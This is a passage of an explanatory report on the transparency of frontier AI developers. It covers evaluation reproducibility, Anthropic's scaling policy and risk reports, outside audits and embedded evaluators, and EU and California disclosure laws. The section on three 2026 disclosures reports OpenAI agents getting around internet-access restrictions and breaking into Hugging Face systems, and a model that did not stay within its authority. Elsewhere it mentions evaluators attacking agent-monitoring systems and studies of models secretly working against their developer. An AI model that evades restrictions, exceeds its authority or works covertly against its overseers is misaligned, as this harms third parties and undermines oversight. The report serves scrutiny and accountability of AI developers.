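A published score is more useful if someone else can repeat the test. Wan and colleagues counted a test as reproducible only if the company had published the code and prompts for it.

| | Companies that published results | Companies that published code and prompts |
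|---|---|---|
| Tests of what the model can do | 12 of 13 | 2 (AI21 Labs and IBM) |
| Tests of its risks | 4 of 13 | 1 (IBM) |
| Tests of how well its mitigations work | 3 of 13 | None |

No company disclosed the overlap between its training data and its tests. The number of companies falls sharply from the top row to the bottom. Wan and colleagues say this is because high scores on ability help to sell a model, while published evidence of risk may help someone sue its developer.

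Open weights only partly make up for missing code. Outsiders can run their own tests on DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models, but to check a figure the developer reported, they also need the developer's prompts and settings. If they get a different result without these, they may have found an error or may have tested the model differently.

A developer can also mislead readers through its choice of results, even if each one is accurate and reproducible. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) describe three ways in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. The developer can test a model for dangerous abilities only with its safeguards on, so that the model looks less dangerous than it would after a jailbreak. It can try several versions of a model on a benchmark and favour the one that does best. Or it can compare its model with a competitor's outdated scores. Researchers have reported the last two practices in general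 tests of ability, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that both could spread to safety testing.

A small calculation shows how much selection can matter. Suppose that a developer has five versions of a model, each with a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, and gives each version 100 questions. The standard deviation of a single score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) = 0.05, or five percentage points.

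The best of five such scores is, on average, about 1.16 standard deviations above the true score. A developer who published only the best would report about 56% for a model whose true score is 50%. On a test of dangerous knowledge, publishing only the lowest score would make the model look safer by the same amount. In both cases the published figure would come from a real run, and readers could detect the problem only if they knew about the other four.

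### Why cards are hard to compare

The Index scores whether a company disclosed its tests, but a customer or regulator may want to know which model performed better on them. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, tried to make that comparison easier by condensing the cards for leading models to the size of a trading card. The 22 model and system cards they collected totaled roughly 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words each, and Anthropic's were the longest.

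The cards differ in content as well as length. Some consist mainly of benchmark scores, while others give more space to safety tests or the decision to deploy. The number of numerical tests ranges from a handful to dozens. Even when two developers use the same benchmark, they may run different versions, choose different subsets of tasks, give the model different tools or allow it different amounts of reasoning. Many scores are now close to the maximum, where a small difference means little. Developers respond by introducing harder tests, which makes new models difficult to compare with old ones.

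Campsie and colleagues point out that a developer may need a test that no one else uses, to measure something that existing benchmarks miss. But this means two companies can each publish a long table of results with very few tests in common. Some of the most important claims have no common scale. For example, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its "most aligned model", but there is no agreed unit for comparing its alignment with that of Claude Fable 5.1.

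They also write that Grok 4.6, from August 2026, was the first Grok model with extensive documentation. xAI's zeros in the Index were for Grok 3, so they may no longer describe the company fairly.

Free Systems' trading-card website, *Model Cards*, covers 28 models from nine developers. Its card for GPT-6 Astra lists a score of 99.9 on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive reasoning. A score so close to 100 leaves later models almost no room to score higher.

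### A checklist for dangerous-capability tests

STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in August 2025, sets out what a developer should report about a test of dangerous abilities. They developed it with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers only benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons, though much of it would apply just as well to benchmarks on hacking. It has 28 criteria in six groups. Some criteria are alternatives, because the details a developer should report depend on whether people or a model grade the test.

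| Group | Examples of what the report should state |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Which threat the test concerns, a sample question, and which scores would confirm or rule out a dangerous ability |
| Construction and grading | The number and type of questions, how the developer set the marking criteria, and how far graders agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact version of the model, which safeguards were on, and the techniques used to bring out its abilities |
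| Model performance | Average or best scores, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | How human experts did and how the developer recruited them, or another comparison and the reason for using it |
| Interpretation | The conclusion about risk, what evidence would overturn it, and any notable disagreement about the results |

These details can change what a score means. Suppose a report states that a model answered 42 of 100 questions correctly, that experts averaged 50%, and that the model is therefore less capable than an expert. If the questions are a random sample of the skill, the standard error is

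√(0.42 × 0.58 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.049.

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 32% to 52%, so it includes the experts' average. The test therefore does not establish that the model is worse than an expert, let alone that it is safe. A reader also needs to know who the experts were, because graduate students and professional virologists would set very different standards. If the safeguards were on, some of the 58 wrong answers may have been refusals.

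Documenting changes to well-known tests also matters. For its o3 model, OpenAI changed the laboratory benchmark ProtocolQA from multiple choice to written answers. OpenAI had a good reason, since this made the test harder and more realistic, but o3's score can't be compared directly with older models' scores on the original version.

The last group of criteria is the most unusual because it covers part of the decision to release a model. Under these criteria, a developer should report how long it allowed for interpreting the results before deployment, and whether people disagreed about what the results meant. It should also predict how models will perform in the near future, so that readers can later check the predictions. Few of the cards described so far contain any of this information. In its account of Opus 5.5, METR says how long it had access, but not how long Anthropic's staff had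 to consider the findings.

Some of the required details could help people who want to build weapons. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a developer leave these out of the report, show them to an independent body such as a national AI security institute, and include a statement from that body. This is more reassuring than an unexplained gap. It would have been a good option for the Apertus team, which kept its weapons-test criteria private for the same reason. Several developers already share many details with national institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares three developers' reports with STREAM. Outsiders may therefore have seen details that a public report omits.

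STREAM measures the quality of the reporting. McCaslin and colleagues state that it does not assess the test itself or the conclusions a developer draws from it. A developer could meet the criteria with a full description of a poor test, though readers would then have enough information to recognise the test as poor. The standard also covers only benchmarks, so readers would not learn from it whether red-teamers had enough time or skill.

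### Evaluation Cards

STREAM needs people to read each report and judge it. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, used software to examine public test results on a much larger scale. Their tool, described in June 2026, collects about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. It takes them from leaderboards, testing software and volunteers, and combines them with descriptions of the benchmarks. It then shows four things about the results:

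- Reproducibility: whether the record includes the basic settings needed to run the test again.
- Completeness: how many of 28 fields are filled in for the benchmark, including its purpose and known limitations.
- Provenance: whether the score comes from the model's developer or from someone else, and what risks are known for the benchmark.
- Comparability: whether scores for the same model differ between set-ups or organisations, and which settings might explain the difference.

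The reproducibility check requires only two settings for an ordinary benchmark: the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the maximum length of its answer. For tests of agents, it also requires the evaluation plan and the limits on the test. Even so, 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one required setting. Every combination for an agent benchmark lacked both the plan and the limits.

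Developers did worse than outsiders on this check. Reuel and colleagues found 180 cases in which a developer and an outside party had both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. On average, the outsiders' records included 16.6% of the basic settings, while the developers' included none. The size of this gap is uncertain because the collection doesn't cover everything developers publish. A setting could appear in a developer's own report and be lost when someone copies the score to a leaderboard. But a reader who found the score on the leaderboard still wouldn't see the setting there.

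The collection also shows how rarely anyone checks a result. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party reported a score. In 181 cases, more than one organisation reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark, and in 94 of these (51.9%) the scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold. For GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, three organisations reported scores ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%.

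These disagreements don't show that anyone misreported a score. The tool applies the same threshold to every test without allowing for chance, so some differences on small benchmarks will be noise. It can also match records wrongly when names are ambiguous. For example, it lists scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for "Llama 3.2" on the same benchmark, but Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models. Many of the other gaps probably come from different settings, but too few settings are on record for readers to find out which.

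Open weights do not solve this problem. Outsiders can test closed models too, and they produced 186 of the 213 results for GPT-5, a closed model they could test through the API. But 202 of the 213 results lacked a basic setting, so nobody else can repeat those tests exactly.

Reuel and colleagues warn that their own tool could encourage "safetywashing", in which developers present a high completeness score as evidence of good testing. Completeness measures only how much of the form someone has filled in. For example, the description of MMLU-Pro, a popular benchmark of general knowledge, has 26 of its 28 fields filled in, but 98% of the 5,079 results reported on the benchmark lack a basic setting. To discourage this misreading, the tool gives no grades and sets no pass mark. That may not be enough, since a company's marketing staff can still quote a completeness score of 93% without explaining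 it. The Index is at least as easy to misuse in this way because it gives each company a single total.

A complete form also can't reveal selective reporting, because a developer could fill in every field for one favourable test and leave out four unfavourable ones. Readers could detect the omission if the developer had published its testing plan before seeing any results, a practice known as preregistration. The Evaluation Cards format has a field for a link to such a plan, but it was empty for every benchmark in the collection.

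## Records of decisions, ethical oversight and outside review

In a safety framework for release decisions, a developer states in advance which abilities it considers dangerous and what precautions each one requires. Outsiders can later compare the developer's conduct with its own rules, somewhat as they can compare a test with its preregistered plan. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI. The comparison works only if the rules don't change and someone outside the company can see what it did.

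### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with a promise not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits itself only to the first.

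In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision, the company explains why. If one developer stopped to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. Two promises to delay remain:

1. If Anthropic has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
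2. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

"Highly capable" means a model has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research. A model that could replace the world's best weapons specialists, but not Anthropic's researchers, would trigger neither promise. A highly capable model would not trigger them either if even one rival at the same level had poor safeguards. A company in that position is under great pressure to cut corners, which is when the old pledge would have mattered most. Anthropic clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it sees fit (Anthropic, 2026, which logs each revision), but this does not oblige it to.

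Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on in important decisions. GovAI defended it with qualifications, judging that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow. Both points seem right. The new text is probably a better guide to what Anthropic will do, but someone who trusted the company because of the old text has a fair complaint. The episode also makes other developers' pledges weaker evidence, since a company can withdraw a pledge before it becomes burdensome.

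Smaller revisions can matter too. In July Anthropic redefined its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it by replacing all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or by contributing to a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. In the second case, progress must run at twice the expected rate and twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient:

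normal year: 3 × 3 = 9 times the effective computing power

year at double the rate: 9 × 9 = 81 times

Anthropic also decided that a steady or falling overall rate of progress does not count as crossing the threshold, even if the rate would be far lower without AI. If AI doubled the pace of research while a chip shortage halved it, the threshold would not be crossed. This makes sense for a threshold meant to catch runaway progress, but it means Anthropic could be below the threshold even if AI contributes a lot to its research.

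### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. Under the April 2025 version, a model at High needed sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needed them during development. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, the chief executive or his designee decided, and a board committee could review the decision. Readers of the gpt-oss card could therefore work out which office made the final decision, although the card did not name anyone or record any objection.

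OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to use independent evaluators, but their wording would let them skip outside tests of a particular model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's promise to use them "when available and feasible" and Anthropic's to use them "as appropriate".

### What a risk report adds

A system card describes one release, while a risk report covers Anthropic's models together. Anthropic introduced risk reports with version 3.0 of its policy, and they appear every three to six months. Each report includes every publicly deployed model, as well as models that only staff use if they pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research is included automatically.

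For each threat, Anthropic must present its evidence, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. It must also report cases where its safeguards changed or lapsed, and discuss whether earlier decisions to use a model internally still seem reasonable in light of later information. A system card published on release day cannot include this review, because the later information does not exist yet.

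The policy also assigns the power to approve and object. The table includes Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board.

| Person or body | Role under the policy | What Anthropic must publish |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Approve the risk report and the development or deployment plans that follow from it | The report, with redactions |
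| Board | Receives the report and staff feedback after approval | Nothing about its discussions |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Receives the same papers, can request an outside review and approves the choice of reviewers | Nothing about its discussions |
| Staff | Comment on the draft; at least 200 read the final report in full | Nothing about their comments |
| Outside reviewers, when Anthropic uses them | Read the report with few or no redactions and criticise its reasoning | Their written findings, for a full review |

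In ordinary cases, two executives decide and the board hears afterwards. But when a decision depends heavily on the argument that rival models already pose similar risks, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves. OpenAI and the Swiss Apertus team both used such comparisons to support open releases, and requiring higher-level approval is a sensible check on an argument that any developer can make. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, so an executive may in practice judge whether the argument was important enough to involve the board.

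Anthropic must disclose each redaction and tries to give a brief reason. It removed a whole appendix from its first risk report, of February 2026, and the table of contents lists the appendix only as redacted. METR, an outside reviewer, examined a version of the section on automated research that included five passages Anthropic had cut from the public text. It also read a draft of the company's internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). For a pilot review in 2025, METR had also interviewed key employees.

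These reviews can change the record, but they can also be slow. METR (2026) published both its original and its updated review of the February report, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the update anticipated. According to METR's list of publications, the original review appeared on 8 May, and reviews of two sections of the August report appeared on 20 October and 5 November. Because a new report may replace the old one after three months, the old one has lost much of its use by then.

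Anthropic must commission a full outside review if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information a reader would need to judge the risk. It must also arrange a review, public or private, whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. In September, Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 had not crossed the research threshold. METR's reviews therefore appear to go beyond what the policy requires, unless the trust asked for them. That is to Anthropic's credit, but it also means the company could stop the reviews.

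An approval does not show that the person who gave it understood the evidence. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that a good safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) used to be evidence of understanding, because people had to understand a system to write one, but that haste and AI-written documents have weakened this evidence. They propose that decision-makers sign a statement that they can explain, challenge and revise the safety argument, and list anything they do not understand. So far the researchers have tried the method on a fictional robotics company and on the argument of a book about human extinction, but have not yet checked whether their tests of understanding work. The list of gaps in understanding seems the most useful part, since no developer's card described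 so far contains one.

### Ethical oversight

Anthropic's policy covers catastrophic risk, and the company leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on social effects. Much of what people usually call research ethics therefore falls outside the policy.

Anthropic's biological weapons trial for Claude 4, for example, involved human participants. A research-ethics board reviewing it would ask what they had agreed to and what dangerous knowledge they might gain. The Responsible Scaling Policy requires Anthropic to publish the results of its evaluations, but not to say whether an ethics board approved the evaluations. LAION's datasheet at least recorded who had decided that its dataset needed no review, and why.

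The policy also does not cover the people who write sample answers or label violent text. BigCode's governance card gave details about these workers without putting the project's technology at risk. A company that hires through an annotation firm may find it harder to publish such details, because the firm may not tell it how much the workers earn.

Anthropic's process for reporting breaches of the policy is much better documented. Employees can report anonymously and can choose a recipient who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint concerns that officer, at least one recipient must sit on the board. The company promises to investigate every report, protect the reporter from retaliation, and update the board each quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements (contracts that forbid criticism of an employer) to stop current or former staff from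 raising safety concerns. In March 2026 it published a fuller version of these rules, which lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

Outsiders can read the reporting procedure but cannot see how often anyone uses it. Anthropic does not have to tell the public even when it confirms a breach that affects safety. A year without reports could mean that everyone complied or that nobody dared to complain. A published yearly count, with a short description of each case, would help readers tell which.

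Anthropic has sometimes volunteered such information. In October 2024 it listed ways it had fallen short of its first policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and keeping the best. The company judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk. Leaving out those techniques could have made a model look less capable than it was. An outsider with the weights could not have known how Anthropic had run its tests.

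### Three disclosures in 2026

Three events at OpenAI in 2026 show how decisions made inside a company reach the public.

In July, it became public that OpenAI had paused the internal deployment of a model designed for long tasks. Neither the model's weights nor its training data would show the pause, because a pause only changes who may use a model. A system card could have described it, but developers normally write those for releases, and this model was used only inside the company. A risk report like Anthropic's would be a more natural place, because it covers internal use and changes in safeguards.

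The second event was a security incident during internal testing, in which OpenAI's agents got around restrictions on internet access and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI investigating, and METR published its report in August. With the weights, outsiders could have tested whether the model tends to break out of its limits, but they would have needed OpenAI's logs to learn what the agents did, what permissions they had, and whether anyone was watching. A card written before the incident could at most have warned that it might happen.

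Even the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, as Charnock and colleagues note. They had so much material that they had to give substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The report is still far better evidence than a company's own summary, because outsiders chose what to look for.

In September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority in internal tests. The public had no weights or system card to examine. If the weights had leaked, testers might have reproduced the behaviour, but they could not have learned from them that OpenAI considered it bad enough to cancel a launch. A developer can publish a system card for a model it withholds, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview,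 but only if it decides to write one.

There may be many more events of this kind. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is an accusation by an opponent in court, but the public has little besides OpenAI's word on the matter.

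### The case for audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) argues that publishing more documents would not solve this problem. Many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential or need an expert to interpret them, and other industries have had poor results from letting companies check their own work. The paper proposes that independent auditors examine private information, verify a developer's safety and security claims, and publish their conclusions, as financial auditors already do with company accounts.

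The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft or tampering, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation because a model can do harm without reaching a customer, as happened in the Hugging Face incident six months later. Auditors would also see governance records and interview staff to find out who had approved a release and whether anyone had objected.

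An audit can be thorough or superficial, and a reader needs to know which. The paper therefore defines four AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess particular systems, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice, and the recommended baseline for advanced AI |
| AAL-2 | Use more private information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risk across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
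| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted and examine the full range of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels are a reason not to read too much into the word "audit". An auditor at AAL-1 might approve a developer that had hidden its worst results, and only an AAL-4 audit would rule this out.

Audits also go out of date. A finding from May that a company's monitoring works may be false in June if engineers have replaced the software. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding list its assumptions and expire automatically when one of them stops being true. Auditors would periodically review things that change slowly, such as safety culture, and use software to monitor those that change daily.

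Current practice falls short of this. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that external evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time. METR came closer to a company-wide audit in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes testing the participating companies' most capable internal models and collecting private information on how they used and monitored AI. The companies decided which of that information METR could disclose.

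### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders can test some systems only where the developer runs them. For example, to find out whether a developer would notice an agent misbehaving, an outsider has to test the developer's monitoring software on the developer's network. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get roughly the same access as an employee and usually work in the developer's offices. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

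METR ran the first trial in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring internal agents and found several vulnerabilities unknown to the company. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and had also found new vulnerabilities. Since one or two people found these flaws in less than a month at each company, more probably remain.

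Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to start by examining the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents may do, and the alignment of the models. Evaluation would be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Developers could redact sensitive information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable, and the evaluators would state whether a redaction affected their conclusions. Serious unresolved problems would go to the board or a similar body. The developer would also publish a plan for acting on the recommendations, so outsiders would have a record of both the criticism and its response.

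#### Have the developers kept their pledges?

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The table shows what had happened by late November.

| Evaluator and host | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk levels, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessors |
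| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with one public report |
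| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Anthropic has largely done what it promised. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR's team at Anthropic has company computers, desks and access to internal systems, though not to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto the findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly without revealing the redacted text. Reaching these terms was difficult. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk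 report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI has started to act on Altman's pledge but has not kept it as he made it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant each further request, although Transluce will publish a list of its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

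Transluce is allowed to test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but not to publish the results. If it found a serious fault in such a model, it would report the finding to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not to the public. This restriction matters particularly in light of the summer's events, because the July pause and the GPT-6.1 Astra decision both concerned models that the public could not use.

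Many AI safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's new safety programme falls far short of the company's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027. Until then, it is fair to call the programme a useful pilot and to hold OpenAI to its larger promise.

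### Objections to outside evaluators

Developers worry most about confidentiality. An evaluator who works with several companies could carry one company's secrets to another, and thieves also target evaluators. In August METR disclosed two security incidents, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, though it believed the attackers had reached nothing sensitive. Working on site reduces this danger because the material stays on the developer's machines. Anthropic also separates its METR team from METR staff who work with the company on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. When details of training or architecture are both trade secrets and evidence of risk, the public may receive a conclusion without the facts behind it.

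Outside reviews also take up time that engineers could spend fixing problems. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts and one staff member to coordinate each visit. Six visitors are a small burden for a company the size of Anthropic, and the vulnerabilities found in the trials probably justified the time. A university team with an open-weight model would find a permanent inspector much harder to accommodate. Qualified evaluators may be scarcer than engineers' time, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a rush to train more could turn audits into a formality.

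The evaluators' dependence on the companies is harder to deal with. OpenAI and Anthropic choose who examines them, and an evaluator who publishes something damaging may not be invited back. Money is only part of the problem. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but both still need the developers' permission to do this work. Goodfire's position is the most awkward. Mowshowitz thinks its role resembles contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

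Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers, and a body to supervise auditors, like the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. This body would help most if it could also appoint the auditor or guarantee its access, because a company could then no longer remove a critical auditor by declining to renew an agreement.

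Outside review also now depends heavily on METR, which tested Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before release, investigated the Hugging Face incident, reviewed Anthropic's risk reports and has evaluators at both Anthropic and OpenAI. If METR made a mistake, or became too close to the people it examines, the public would have a less accurate picture of both developers. Charnock and colleagues recommend using several evaluators, but this helps only if they sometimes examine the same thing. OpenAI has given each of its four evaluators a different subject, so one is unlikely to catch another's error.

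Outsiders can repeat an evaluator's tests on an open-weight model, but they cannot repeat METR's examination of Anthropic's monitoring. Readers have to judge that examination by METR's methods, the limits it reported on its access, and its record of publishing findings that the companies it examined disliked.

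## What the law requires developers to publish or file

Anthropic and OpenAI invited their outside evaluators and could decline to renew the agreements. The EU's AI Act and two California laws, by contrast, require developers to describe their training data, their tests or their plans for dangerous models. The public gets the most general documents, while the more detailed ones go to regulators and to companies that build products on the models.

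### Summaries of training data

The EU and California both require developers to publish a summary of their training data, but not the data itself. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Under a rough guide in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model may count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, images or video. Under the legal text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, the developer must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, using a template from the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator.

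California's law, AB 2013, covers 12 topics, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, explains. They fall into four groups:

- Origin: the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them.
- Content: the kinds of data, the number of data points (a range or estimate will do for data that keeps changing), and the purpose they serve.
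- Rights and privacy: whether the data includes protected works, personal information or aggregate information about consumers.
- Handling: how and why the developer cleaned the data, when it collected the data and first used it, and whether it used synthetic data.

Since 1 January 2026, developers have had to post this summary before offering a generative AI system, or a substantial update to one, to people in California. The law covers systems released since January 2022, including free ones, and has no general exemption for small companies or open-weight models. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model and releases the result would apparently have to post a summary too, but might not know what data the original developer used.

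OpenAI's summary groups the data for its various systems into broad sources, including public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It dates the start of collection to around 2018. xAI's summary also uses broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. An illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's model Grok was trained on one of her drawings might find a source and a collection period to investigate, but neither company has to provide a searchable list of works. OpenAI's 2020 description of GPT-3's data was more useful in one way, because it covered a single model and gave a percentage for each source.

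*What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) supports the law and compares these summaries to the ingredient lists on food. It also cites the discovery of child abuse images in a public dataset as evidence that transparency prevents harm. That example supports a stronger law than AB 2013, because Thiel needed the dataset itself to find the images. A summary that listed "public internet data" would not have helped him.

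### xAI's lawsuit over AB 2013

xAI sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before the first summaries were due, according to Mother Jones' *Center for Investigative Reporting Files Brief in xAI’s Lawsuit*. The magazine's publisher supports the law in court and is suing OpenAI over copyright, but it reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are complying with AB 2013.

In a January motion, xAI (2026) argued that the law is too vague, violates the company's right to free speech, and unconstitutionally takes its property. On 4 March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement while the case continued. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which the US Constitution protects less strongly than political speech. He also found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. According to Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta*, he found that the company had not shown the law would affect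 its trade secrets either.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The judges seemed sceptical of its case at a hearing on 18 November 2026, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. But one of them, Danielle Forrest, asked the state's lawyer where California's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November, so developers must still post their summaries. Its ruling will decide only whether xAI gets temporary relief, and the constitutional questions will remain open.

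The two sides disagree mainly about the level of detail. xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that it wants only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports the state, arguing that the law informs users without unduly burdening the company. California has the better argument as long as summaries stay as general as the current ones. However, if it wins because the summaries are general, it may find it harder to demand the names of particular websites or book collections later.

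Nine days before the hearing, the same court ruled on two California climate-reporting laws. The National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) explains that the state can, for now, require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, because these are facts about the business. The state probably cannot require them to report climate-related financial risks, because those reports involve prediction and subjective judgement.

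A list of data sources is more like the emissions figures than the climate-risk reports, which helps California against xAI. But SB 53, the state's law on dangerous models, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. If a developer challenged that requirement, a court could compare the summaries to the climate-risk reports. The comparison would be imperfect because the results of a hacking test are facts, even if the developer's opinion of the danger is not. The climate ruling could also be appealed further.

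### Documents for regulators and business customers

The AI Act also requires two sets of documents that the public does not normally see. One is technical documentation on how the developer trained and tested the model, including its evaluation results. The AI Office and national regulators can request it and must keep it confidential. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the required contents include the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, architecture and number of weights.

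The other set is for companies that want to build the model into their systems. It must help them understand what the model can and cannot do, so that they can meet their own legal duties. The developer may protect its trade secrets.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Its standard Model Documentation Form covers much of this information. Developers that sign the Code promise to answer reasonable requests from business customers within 14 days if the customer needs the answer to understand the model or comply with the Act.

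A regulator can therefore learn which tests a developer ran, and the results, by requesting the technical documentation. If a model causes no visible trouble, regulators may never request it, and nobody outside the company will notice what is missing from it.

### The open-source exemption

Developers of some open models do not have to prepare either set of documents. To find out whether a model qualifies, a developer has to check three things:

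1. The licence. It must be a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model.
2. The published material. The weights, information about the architecture and information about how to use the model must all be public.
3. The risk. The model must not be one with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models.

The table shows what happens to each duty. Its entries on representatives and systemic risk draw on BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* and Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024).

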